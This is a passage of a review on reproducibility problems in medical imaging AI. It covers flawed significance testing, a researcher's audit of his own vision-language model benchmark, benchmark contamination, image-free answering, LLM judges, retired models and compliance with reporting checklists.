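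The usual significance test, paired bootstrapping, does not protect against this. Researchers draw many random samples from the test cases and count how often one method beats the other. Bosma and colleagues applied the test to pairs of trainings of the same method, where any claim that one method is better must be false. At the 5% level, a sound test should make such a claim in 5% of comparisons, but this one did so in 26 of 174, or 15%. At the 0.1% level, the rate of false claims was 17 times what it should have been. The 174 comparisons count each pair of trainings in both directions and come from only 24 trainings, so the 15% is less precise than it would be with 174 independent comparisons. However, more than 22,000 comparisons between the individual networks gave almost the same rate.

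Bootstrapping is still the right way to estimate whether one trained network would beat another on new patients, which is what a hospital choosing between two products needs to know. A paper on a new training method makes a broader claim, that the method would also win if someone trained the network again.

To test that claim, Bosma and colleagues recommend training each method several times and then shuffling which score belongs to which method. If shuffled scores often produce a difference as large as the real one, the difference may be due to chance. In simulations, this permutation test had a false-positive rate of 4.7%, close to the intended 5%. But the repeated training takes a lot of computing time. Training one of their nnU-Net systems once took about 180 processor hours, so training two methods ten times each would take 3,600, almost the whole computing budget of their study.

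### Competition winners

Competitions avoid some of these problems, because each team tunes its own method and an organiser scores them all on the same hidden images. But the leading teams' scores are often very close. In PI-CAI, a competition to detect prostate cancer on MRI, the top three scored 0.757, 0.752 and 0.752. Bosma and colleagues had found a standard deviation of 0.013 in this score when they retrained their own system for the same task. If every team's method varies as much, the winner would win again in only 38% of simulated retrainings, compared with 20% for each of five equally good teams. The 38% may be too high, because the simulation treats each team's score as its true average, and the winner probably had some luck.

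Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, studied sampling error in eight competitions on Kaggle, which scores entries on a public test set during the contest and on a private one at the end. They estimated the noise in each evaluation from the spread of the differences between methods' public and private scores, then compared it with the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. In five competitions, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia and bleeding in the brain, the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the gap, a sign that teams had fitted their methods to the public images. Only the competitions on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves had a winner whose lead exceeded the noise.

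This comparison is somewhat unfair to the winners, because a lead smaller than the noise may still be real. If the private set happens to contain difficult patients, all scores fall together and the order can stay the same. The noise is a better guide to how much a winning score will change at the next hospital than to whether the lead is real.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina advise using at least several hundred test cases, and preferably thousands. They also recommend including simple, older methods among the baselines, such as the support vector machine that came within 0.01 of the best network in Wen's Alzheimer's study. But with enough test cases, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant, so they point to superiority testing, in which researchers set the smallest improvement worth having and test whether the new method exceeds it.

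## A 2026 audit of a chest X-ray benchmark for vision-language models

Comparisons between methods also assume that the computer ran the experiment the paper describes. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) checked his own pilot study and found that the computer had not run the experiment described.

Kozłowski, an independent researcher in Kraków, had wanted to compare two prompts, A and B, for generating chest X-ray reports with vision-language models. He chose 30 studies from MIMIC-CXR and five model families, including Claude, Gemini and Qwen, so the plan required 30 × 5 × 2 = 300 calls. Another language model then turned each generated report into labels for 14 findings, and the pilot's score was the number of labels that matched those from the radiologist's original report.

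He noticed the first discrepancies while correcting the paper for submission. For the audit, he examined the code, image files, outputs and publications as they stood on 27 July 2026, without rerunning any models.

### Six states of one result

Kozłowski follows a result through six states, because a correct record of one state doesn't guarantee that the next is correct.

| State | What it covers | What went wrong |
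|---|---|---|
| Intended | The plan: two prompts, frontal X-rays, official test set | The selection code also admitted validation images, and the records don't show which set each image came from. |
| Executed | The text and images that reached the models | All 60 Claude calls labelled A or B used a third prompt, C. Four images had reversed brightness. |
| Observed | The saved outputs | Two files were empty, although the log called them successful, and one was missing. |
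| Analysed | The labels and pairs in the statistics | The program paired answers by their position in a list. |
| Reported | The paper | Model names and main results changed from one correction to the next. |
| Released | The files readers can download | The public archive still contained old tables, figures and model names. |

The prompt error came from an ordinary feature of Python. One part of the program had already copied prompt C when another part tried to replace it with A or B, and the copy did not change. The file names and progress messages still referred to A and B, so the outputs looked like a complete comparison. Checking the text of one outgoing request would have revealed the mistake. Kozłowski had not saved the requests, so he inferred the error from the code.

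The images were reversed because the program ignored a setting in the DICOM files that specifies whether the lowest pixel value means black or white. As a result, the models received something like a photographic negative for four studies. The files for those four studies also did not record the direction of the X-ray beam, and a fifth study was a side view, so only 25 of the 30 studies could be confirmed as frontal. The 30 studies came from only 28 patients.

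### Why the statistics could be repaired but the experiment could not

With 30 studies and 14 findings, each of the ten combinations of model and prompt should have 420 answers, each scored 1 if it matches the reference label and 0 if not. The original program dropped missing answers separately for each combination, then cut all ten lists to the length of the shortest, 383. If a list lacks its second answer, the third moves into second place, and from there on the program compares answers about different findings or patients.

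The pilot used Cochran's Q, which tests whether several methods are right equally often on the same cases. It can be written as

Q = (k − 1)·(k·ΣC² − T²) / ΣR(k − R),

where k is the number of combinations (here 10), C the number of matches for one combination, T the total number of matches, and R the number of combinations that match on one case. A case on which all ten agree adds nothing to the denominator, while one on which five match adds 5 × 5 = 25. Shuffled pairs create false disagreement, which raises the denominator and lowers Q.

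Kozłowski paired the answers by study and finding and kept the 369 cases that were complete for all ten combinations. Q rose, as one would expect, from 154.73 to 182.29, although the set of cases had also changed. Of the 45 pairwise comparisons of combinations, 27 had a p-value below 0.05, up from 26. After adjustment for the number of tests, 20 did, up from 18.

He could make this correction because he still had the individual labels and knew which study and finding each belonged to. But no calculation can produce the answers Claude would have given to prompts A and B. The corrected p-values aren't reliable evidence of differences between the models either, because they were calculated as if 14 findings from the same X-ray were independent.

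The other four model families did receive different prompts, so the routing error alone would not invalidate their results. Their labels are the larger problem, because nobody had checked them against a radiologist's and the labelling model received only the first 4,000 characters of five long reports, all written by Claude. The results also depended on arbitrary choices. Leaving out the label "no finding" changed which prompt did better for one model family, and counting uncertain findings as positive did the same for another.

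Kozłowski therefore withdrew the ranking of the five models and the claim that prompt B reduced hallucinations. The pilot had measured disagreement between two sets of automatic labels, not whether a model described something absent from the image. Removing the five doubtful studies and both Claude combinations would leave 25 × 8 = 200 of the 300 planned calls. He declined to publish a new ranking from those 200 because the labels would still be unchecked and he would have chosen the subset after seeing the errors.

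### The proposed benchmark contract

To catch such errors earlier, Kozłowski proposes a "benchmark contract", a set of automatic checks that stop the program when a run departs from the plan. Its eight clauses cover the choice of patients, the pixels, the prompt, the model, the outputs, the labels, the analysis and the released files. For the prompt, for example, the program computes a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes) of each outgoing request, and the run fails if two prompts that should differ have the same hash. Under reporting checklists such as CLAIM, researchers are expected to describe these things, whereas the contract would test whether the description matches what ran.

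Much of the contract is still a proposal. The accompanying software passes 36 tests, but these use invented records and summary files. It checks prompts and outputs and partly checks patients, pixels and analysis, but the clauses on model identity and labels exist only as written specifications. Nobody has used the full contract in a new study, so it isn't known how many errors it would miss or how often it would stop a sound experiment. It also doesn't measure whether an experiment is worth running, because a badly chosen prompt still has a valid hash.

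The audit is good evidence that these failures occurred in one project, partly because researchers have little reason to invent errors in their own work, but it cannot show how common such failures are. Kozłowski designed the pilot, audited it and decided which claims to withdraw, so he may have overlooked other mistakes, and no independent group has repeated the audit. Outsiders can run his statistical code on synthetic data, but they cannot recalculate the counts of 27 and 20 significant comparisons because the patient-level data are restricted.

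### Models that change or disappear

Some of the missing evidence had never been on Kozłowski's computer. The companies that ran the models knew which version had answered each call, but he had not kept a complete record. Others can store and rerun a CheXNet-style network because it is a file, but a provider can update or withdraw a remote model at any time.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of specific language models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model or was due to retire it within two years of publication. In 256 mentions (2.9%), the provider had retired the model before the paper was published. The 41.6% is a share of all mentions, including those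 of models whose weights anyone can download, which they count as never retiring. Among commercial models with a traceable version, the share is 54%.

Those papers cover all of biomedicine, not only imaging. A retired model rules out an exact rerun, but it does not make the original result wrong. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of language models, reports an attempt to call its models again. The provider had withdrawn four of the eight variants in the main results a month after the measurements. Much of the analysis could still be checked against 293 saved raw outputs.

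A model can also change while keeping its name. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* reports that GPT-4 answered 88.0% of 191 British medical exam questions correctly in June 2023 and 93.7% in December 2024. Some of that rise could be ordinary variation between runs, but readers of a paper that identifies the model only as "GPT-4" can't tell which performance to expect. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) warns that hidden settings and sudden updates may also affect results for models tested through a public chat website.

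Downloadable models avoid most of this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a researcher with the weights and enough computing power can keep running one fixed version. Even then, outputs can vary slightly with the hardware.

### A second model as the judge

When a vision-language model writes a free-text report, researchers often use another language model to label or score it. That adds a second source of variation, because the score can change even if the report does not.

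*RadMatch* (2026) measured this by scoring the same pairs of generated and reference reports repeatedly. CRIMSON, a scoring method that uses the remote model GPT-5.2, gave an identical score every time for 62%, 50% and 19% of the pairs in three datasets. RadMatch itself, which uses a downloadable model, did so for 99.5%, 99.5% and 76%. The comparison somewhat favours RadMatch because it counts errors, and whole numbers repeat more easily than finer scores. The gap is much smaller on a measure that compares the variation between runs with the differences between reports (0.957 to 1.000 for RadMatch, 0.919 to 0.970 for CRIMSON, where 1 is perfect). Running RadMatch on different hardware or with a different workload changed the count for 7% to 26% of pairs but barely affected its agreement with radiologists.

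A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model given blank or unrelated images answered as if it had received the right one. People who checked a sample of the answers put the rate at 39%. A judge that received a caption of the image put it at 45%, and a judge that read only the answer put it at 74%, nearly double the human figure.

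### Test images in the training data

Developers train general models on huge collections of internet text and images, which may include public medical benchmarks. Outside researchers usually cannot search those collections, so they have to look for indirect signs of contamination, the form of leakage in which a model's training data included test material.

Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four such methods on downloadable models. They first compared the benchmarks' images with 1.85 million figures from open-access medical papers, which many developers use for training. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match according to one image-comparison network and 4.2% according to another. They inspected all 20 matched images and found that 19 showed the same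 kind of view but a different patient, while one might have been a true copy. Without this inspection, the automatic search would have reported serious contamination where there was almost none, much as the difference hash did for Kermany's X-rays of children.

Their second method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random order. A model that has never seen the benchmark should not. Using 10,000 random shuffles, Xu and colleagues found a sign of exposure for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE (p = 0.0005). On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another benchmark, they found signs of exposure for all five models they tested.

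The control was BLIP-2, an older general model with no known training on medical questions. It showed no preference for the published order on SLAKE or OmniMedVQA, but it did on PathVQA, a pathology benchmark on which one of the medical study's four models had also seemed contaminated. The likely cause is that PathVQA groups questions from the same source, which makes its order more predictable even for a model that wasn't trained on it. BLIP-2 is an imperfect control because a stronger model might detect patterns in the order that BLIP-2 misses.

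The other two methods looked for questions that were suspiciously easy for a model. Both gave strong signals on SLAKE, but the signals were nearly the same for BLIP-2, so the team rejected these signals as evidence of contamination.

The audit does not show that contamination raised a score. On SLAKE questions whose images had a close match, the models gave each word or word fragment of the correct answer between 20% less and 31% more probability than on the other questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that any advantage from the image overlap is too small to detect. The 31% figure is for Qwen2.5-VL, the model that also showed a sign of exposure, so a small effect for that model remains possible. The audit did not cover commercial models such as GPT or Gemini.

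New, unpublished images are a better safeguard. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, selected 200 chest X-ray studies from a previously unreleased collection. They published 100 and withheld the other 100 for tests run by the Radiological Society of North America. A hidden set of 100 is small, so a model that gets 80% right has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The set also leaves out many ambiguous cases, because they kept only studies for which at least two of three radiologists fully accepted the labels a language model had suggested. Of the 1,000 studies reviewed, 381 met this standard.

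Testing a remote model can expose the images. The organisation that distributes MIMIC-CXR lets researchers send its images to online services only if the provider neither stores nor trains on them. Kozłowski could not confirm from his files that the pilot's accounts had met those conditions.

### Correct answers without the image

A model can answer a test question correctly without using the X-ray, even if it has never seen the question before. The wording may reveal the answer, or the correct option may be the most common diagnosis.

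In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and gave the questions to four leading commercial models without mentioning that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The team also trained a small language model that cannot process images on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On hidden test questions, this model beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the test questions were hidden, the small model must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers write questions.

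The 70% to 80% of accuracy that models keep without images partly reflects guessing. A model that answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them keeps 67% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their own results for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

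Other tests show that the effect of removing images depends on the benchmark. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% with images and 74.3% without, while GPT-5.1 did not improve with images. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of CT and MRI scans, accuracy without images fell almost to chance, which shows that benchmark makers can write questions that require the image.

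For existing benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. But the rule also deletes lucky guesses. If m models guess independently among c options, the expected share of deleted questions is

1 − (1 − 1/c)^m,

or 49% for three models and five options. In MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five options, the rule deleted 77%, so guessing could account for much of the loss but probably not all of it. Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule with five models to ten benchmarks. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from pure guessing. For open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, it flagged 17.5%.

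The scores on the remaining questions are hard to interpret too. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The rule had kept only questions that the model had initially answered wrong. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute measures of ability.

Swapping the image tests more directly whether a model uses it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight downloadable systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. For questions about whether a finding was present, they also replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once with the same label for that finding and once with the opposite label. A system that reads the image should change its answer mainly when the label is opposite. The table gives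 percentages for seven of the systems.

| System | Input | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
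| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier using RAD-DINO | Image only | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 |

The classifier in the last row could answer only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, so its accuracy is not strictly comparable with the others.

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often under both swaps, which suggests that its answers depended on the image but not on the finding. The text-only model was more accurate than both, mainly because it usually answered yes and one group of 452 questions covered only findings that were present. It scored 91.8% on that group, where always answering yes would score 100%. Its balanced accuracy on all questions about whether a finding was present was 49.4%, no better than chance.

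Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the better systems kept about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. The image-only classifier also kept 40.5% without seeing the question, so the systems' result does not mean that half of their correct answers came from the wording. The classifier must have misread some of the new X-rays, and some of the X-rays' labels, which came from reports, may have been wrong. The gap between the last two columns is better evidence that a system uses the image, and it is 23 to 31 points for Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma.

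The systems fell into the same groups when the team repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

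## Reporting standards: what they ask for and how far papers comply

Many of the failures described above stayed hidden because a paper left out a simple fact, such as whether the researchers had split a dataset by patient or by image. Reporting standards list the facts a paper should contain. Panels of researchers, doctors and journal editors write them. Authors check their manuscripts against these lists before submission, and reviewers can use them to spot gaps.

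*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) covers any study that applies AI to medical images. This version, revised from the 2020 original after two rounds of surveys among 72 experts, has 44 items. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that use images or any other data to estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will develop it. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 parts. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies that measure how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. It builds on a 2015 standard for diagnostic tests in general. Of its 40 items, 14 are new and four are revised, according to the study protocol *AUDIT-AI*.

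The table gives the numbers of the items that matter most for the failures in the earlier sections.

| Topic | CLAIM (2024) | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | 19, 20: method of dividing the images, and whether by image, patient or a higher level | 12a: use of the data, including any partition | 15b: training and testing of the system, with sample sizes |
| Choice of labels | 10: subsets of images or text, with no mention of labels | 8a: definition of the outcome and reason for choosing it | 15c, 16c: thresholds and categories, and whether the team set them in advance |
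| Missing or doubtful cases | 12: handling of missing data | 11: handling of missing data and reasons for omitting any | 19, 20: handling of indeterminate and missing results |
| Uncertainty | 29: standard deviations or confidence intervals | 23a: confidence intervals, including for subgroups | 31: precision, such as 95% confidence intervals |
| External test | 33: description of the external data, or a justification for having none | 16: differences between development and test data | 29: differences between the external data and the rest |
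| Code | 43: location of software, model or data | 18f: availability of the analysis code | 40a: availability of data and code, with any restrictions |

CLAIM is the most specific about splits. Images in different splits should generally be "disjoint at the patient level or higher" (item 20), and teams that work with public data should "use established splits" (item 19). The second rule would have prevented much of the confusion over ChestX-ray14 once it had an official split. Collins and colleagues rule out shared patients only in their glossary definition of test data, and STARD-AI has no item on the subject. STARD-AI is better on doubtful cases, since its item 19 covers the nodules that many groups drop from LIDC-IDRI.

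Tejani and colleagues also discourage the word "validation", because machine-learning researchers use it for tuning a model, while doctors may take it to mean that testing has shown the model to be valid. They recommend "internal testing" for tests on held-out images from the same dataset and "external testing" for tests on images from elsewhere.

### Disclosure rules and tools for judging bias

Most of these items are disclosure rules, so a team can follow them and still do poor research. For example, an Alzheimer's study can describe its data split completely by stating "We divided the slices at random", even though such a split ruins the study. Item 18f of TRIPOD+AI reads "Provide details of the availability of the analytical code", and authors can comply by writing that the code is not available. Collins and colleagues write that their checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool" and refer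 readers who want to judge a study to PROBAST and its successor, PROBAST+AI.

The group planned the reporting list and the bias tool as a pair in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* summarises PROBAST+AI as a tool for assessing the risk of bias in four areas: participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Roberts and colleagues first used CLAIM to remove COVID-19 papers with too little detail, then rated the rest in the same four areas. This order makes sense because nobody can judge a data split that a paper does not describe.

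REFORMS (2024), whose developers include Kapoor and Narayanan, is a checklist for machine learning in any science and includes questions about leakage. The organisers of the MICCAI conference have asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist, and people proposing a competition there submit its design on a fixed template beforehand. Metrics Reloaded helps researchers choose a measure that suits their problem. For example, it would steer a team away from accuracy for a rare disease, but it has little to do with whether others can reproduce the score.

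### Which item would reveal which failure

| Failure | Item that would reveal it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient overlap | CLAIM 20 | The authors describe the split wrongly, or the dataset has no patient identifiers. |
| Duplicate images | None in CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI; REFORMS has a question on duplicates | The search misses altered copies. |
| Network chosen by its test score | CLAIM 26, on how the team selected the final model | The authors forget or omit informal looks at the test score. |
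| Source confounding | TRIPOD+AI 20b, on patients and outcomes for each data source | Nobody knows where the images in a merged dataset came from. |
| Chosen labels | None fully; TRIPOD+AI 8a requires a reason for the choice | The authors find a good reason after seeing the results. |
| Excluded cases | STARD-AI 19 and CLAIM 35 | The paper gives no score with those cases included. |
| Chosen pixels | None directly; the counts in STARD-AI 30 would give it away | The authors do not regard outlining vessels as diagnosis and use another checklist. |
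| Missing code | CLAIM 43, TRIPOD+AI 18f, STARD-AI 40a | The authors disclose that they will not share it. |
| Weak baselines | The MICCAI checklist, on how authors tuned their baselines | Readers cannot measure the effort that went into tuning. |
| Computer ran a different experiment | None | The authors honestly describe the plan. |

The item relevant to source confounding is easy to overlook because its wording doesn't mention the problem. Under item 20b of TRIPOD+AI, authors report the sample size and the number of outcome events for each source. With those two numbers, a reader can quickly do the calculation in the section on merged datasets, without the code or the images. Suppose a table lists 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, 900 with pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, 100 with pneumonia. Then 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones come from A, and a model that recognises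 only the hospital has an AUC of ½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90.

Item 30 of STARD-AI requires a table of the system's answers against the correct ones, so the entries add up to the number of cases scored. If papers on DRIVE had printed such a table for pixels, readers could have told from the total whether the scores included the black border of the eye photographs, instead of having to infer it from rounded scores.

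CLAIM's only rule on baselines, in item 28, is that authors should compare their model with previously published ones. A team can comply by running an old method once with default settings. If teams follow this rule without the question from the MICCAI checklist, it could even lead to more weak baselines, because it adds comparisons without setting a standard for them.

No item on any reporting form would have revealed Kozłowski's prompt error, because he would have written that Claude had received prompts A and B. His proposed benchmark contract is meant to catch such errors.

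### How many papers share code and data

*Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis* (Moassefi, Rouzrokh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed papers published in the *Journal of Digital Imaging* between January 2020 and January 2022. Eighty of them presented a deep-learning tool for medical images. Of these 80, 35 used public data but only five released their code, so outsiders could rerun at most 6% of the studies from public material.

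Radiologists share data even less often than the 35 papers in the *Journal of Digital Imaging* suggest. Those papers mostly used data that someone else had already released, which is easier than releasing one's own. Only 12% of radiology articles come with their primary data, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*, a report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology. Although 82% of imaging journals have a data-sharing policy, almost none require sharing.

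*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* provides the broadest count. It searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024 and reports that 74% used private data or did not share code. The papers cover all kinds of medical data, including health records and heart signals. About 60% to 70% of papers at three specialist conferences used public data, compared with 25% of those from PubMed.

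The 74% is probably too high. The team searched the papers for the names of well-known datasets and for links to sites such as GitHub, rather than reading them. When they read 30 papers to check the method, they found public data in 50%, while the search had found it in only 33%. For code, both methods gave 23%, but only because the search's errors on individual papers cancelled out.

They also found that papers with both public data and shared code had 110% more citations on average than papers with neither, and present this as a reason to share. This is weak evidence that sharing itself attracts citations, because well-known groups may both share more and get cited more, and a paper on a popular public dataset has a larger audience to begin with.

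Some of the obstacles to sharing data are real. Tobias Penzkofer, a radiologist in Berlin, told the congress that researchers often remove the patient's details from a scan's file header but overlook a dose report inside the image itself, which still shows the full name. Someone could also reconstruct a recognisable face from a head scan. He estimated that one patient's record of test results, dates and diagnoses contains 50 to 105 bits of information, whereas 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Preparing and storing data safely also costs about 6% of grant awards at one American institution. These obstacles don't explain why 75 of the 80 teams in Moassefi's review did not release their code, since code contains no patient data.

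### How closely papers follow CLAIM

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier reviews that had scored papers against the 42-item 2020 version of CLAIM. It has individual data for 421 papers. The median paper reported 26 items, or 68% of those that applied to it. One paper in ten reported less than half of its applicable items.

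Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers they applied to. They include the reason for the sample size, measures of uncertainty, an analysis of the model's errors, the location of the study protocol, the handling of missing data and the flow of patients through the study. Readers need the last two to find out which cases a team left out.

The 68% score excludes items that reviewers judged not applicable, which were about four of the 42 for a typical paper, since 26 is 68% of about 38. One of the items they most often excluded was the level at which the training and test sets are separate, which they marked as not applicable in at least half of the papers. This is hard to understand, because any study that splits its images has to split them by image, scan, patient or hospital. As a result, a paper can fail to say whether the same patients appear in both sets without lowering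 its score.

The figures are rough in other ways too. Koçak and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, which raises compliance. They also included papers from as far back as 1997, before CLAIM existed. In the broader part of the study, 28 of the 33 reviews had several people score the papers, but only three of those measured how well the scorers agreed. The 2020 checklist also had no separate item for code, so a paper could score 100% without sharing or mentioning any.

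Authors who say they followed CLAIM often give no evidence. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises an earlier review, which Koçak also worked on. Of the 118 papers reviewed, 70 mentioned some kind of adherence without evidence, and only 12 supplied a completed checklist. When the reviewers compared the claims with the text, an average of 81% held up.

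A completed checklist can also leave out important information. One team filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a preprint about acoustic measurements but left nine entries blank, including the sample size, the protocol and the availability of data and code. Readers can at least see these gaps in the form, whereas a sentence such as "we followed STARD-AI" would not reveal them.

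### Untouched test sets and margins of error in surgical AI

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, examined a narrower field in more detail. They screened the 2023 MICCAI conference and found 46 papers on AI in surgery, about three quarters of which used video. Only 47% clearly reported a test set that had remained untouched until the end, and in 37% this was unclear. No whole number out of 46 rounds to 47%, so the team must have calculated this share from a slightly different total, such as 20 out of 43.

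Only one of the 46 papers gave confidence intervals, and only one contained enough detail for others to reproduce it. The team also screened 89 papers from the 2025 conference and found no general improvement. The share with an unclear test set had doubled to 74%. Part of that rise may come from the method, because one person did the second screening with a shorter list of questions, and readers can disagree about what counts as clear.

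The same study shows that a paper can report an uncertainty, as all three checklists require, and still badly understate it. A surgical video consists of thousands of similar frames, so researchers who treat every frame as a separate case overestimate how much evidence they have. Reinke and colleagues tested this on 2,231 frames from ten operations. They calculated intervals for the Dice score first by sampling frames at random, then by sampling whole videos and frames within them. The second method, which accounts for the similarity between frames from the same patient, gave intervals 2.3 times as wide.

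A standard formula from survey statistics explains why. If each video contributes m frames and the scores of two frames from the same video have a correlation of ρ, then

true width / naive width = √(1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

With about 223 frames per video, a correlation of only 0.02 between frames of the same video is enough to produce a ratio of 2.3. The correlation is weak, but each video has so many frames that a sample of 2,231 carries about as much information as 420 independent frames. On a second task, recognising what the surgeon is doing, the correct intervals for one measure were 13 times as wide as the naive ones. Chest X-ray datasets with several images per patient have the same problem in a milder form.

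The way scores are averaged can also determine which method ranks first. Two thirds of the 46 papers lack a clear explanation of how scores were combined. Reinke and colleagues ranked ten programs from a past competition by frame, as the organisers had, and then in five other reasonable ways, such as by video or by phase of the operation. Four of the five produced a different winner. A team could therefore report its measure and score, and satisfy most reviewers, without mentioning the averaging choice that put its method first.

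### Whether research has become more rigorous

Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* and co-wrote CLAIM, believes that radiology AI research has become much more rigorous and reproducible, and that researchers and journals have adapted quickly (AuntMinnieEurope, *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing*, 2026). He does not consider the work finished, and in a talk he urged researchers to catch problems such as data leakage before publication (*Guiding the Future of AI Science in Radiology*).

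Francesco Sardanelli, a radiologist in Milan, is much more pessimistic. At the 2026 congress he said that well below half of results in cancer research hold up when others retest them, and added, "I don't think the situation is different in medical imaging." This is an expert's opinion, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, and it extrapolates from another field. Nobody has retested a random sample of imaging papers, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

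The two men may be looking at different papers. An editor of a leading journal sees authors who know the checklists and reviewers who enforce them. Koçak and colleagues found that papers in the top quarter of journals by impact followed CLAIM more closely, and that *Radiology* had the highest median adherence among the ten journals with the most papers in their sample. Most published studies appear in other journals. Sardanelli is also talking about whether outsiders can check a result, which requires data and code, however well written the methods section is.

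The trends are mixed. In the Alzheimer's reviews, the share of studies with a high risk of leakage fell over time. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* found that code sharing had increased at specialist conferences but had changed little among PubMed papers. The surgical papers of 2025 were no better than those of 2023. Practice has probably improved where conferences and journals insist on it, with little change elsewhere.

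### Whether checklists change results or only descriptions

Papers published after the CLAIM checklist came out in 2020 reported a higher percentage of its items than earlier papers, but the number of items reported did not differ significantly. The checklist may not explain the higher percentage, since reporting may have been improving anyway and compliance did not rise further between 2020 and 2024, as more researchers heard about CLAIM. Descriptions of pre-processing became somewhat less common after 2020, although this was the step that kept Gryska and colleagues from rebuilding one of their two brain tumour methods.

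Better descriptions would also need to lead to better experiments. An author might read that each data split should contain different patients, realise that the team assigned slices to splits at random, and rerun the experiment. For this to happen, the checklist must state the correct practice, as CLAIM does for patients. An item that only asks for a description helps if a reviewer recognises the flaw in the method described.

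A successful checklist would probably lower published scores, since the Alzheimer's studies with a low risk of leakage reported much lower accuracy than those with a high risk. If a journal began to enforce patient-level splits, the average accuracy of its papers should drop relative to similar journals that had not changed their rules. None of the adherence studies compared scores in this way. They measured what authors wrote, so they don't show whether anyone changed an experiment.

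Following a checklist also does not ensure that inherited code is correct. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* points out that many teams reuse unaudited data-processing programs from earlier papers. A team can describe such a program accurately, as its original documentation does, and still pass on an error that neither the team nor the program's developers have noticed.

### Hidden test sets

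Some measures depend less on authors' honesty and memory because they make certain errors impossible or easy to detect. With a hidden test set, an organiser keeps the images and labels, runs each team's program and publishes the scores. Teams cannot train on the test images, drop difficult nodules or report only the five findings on which they did best. The organiser also scores every team on the same pixels with the same formula.

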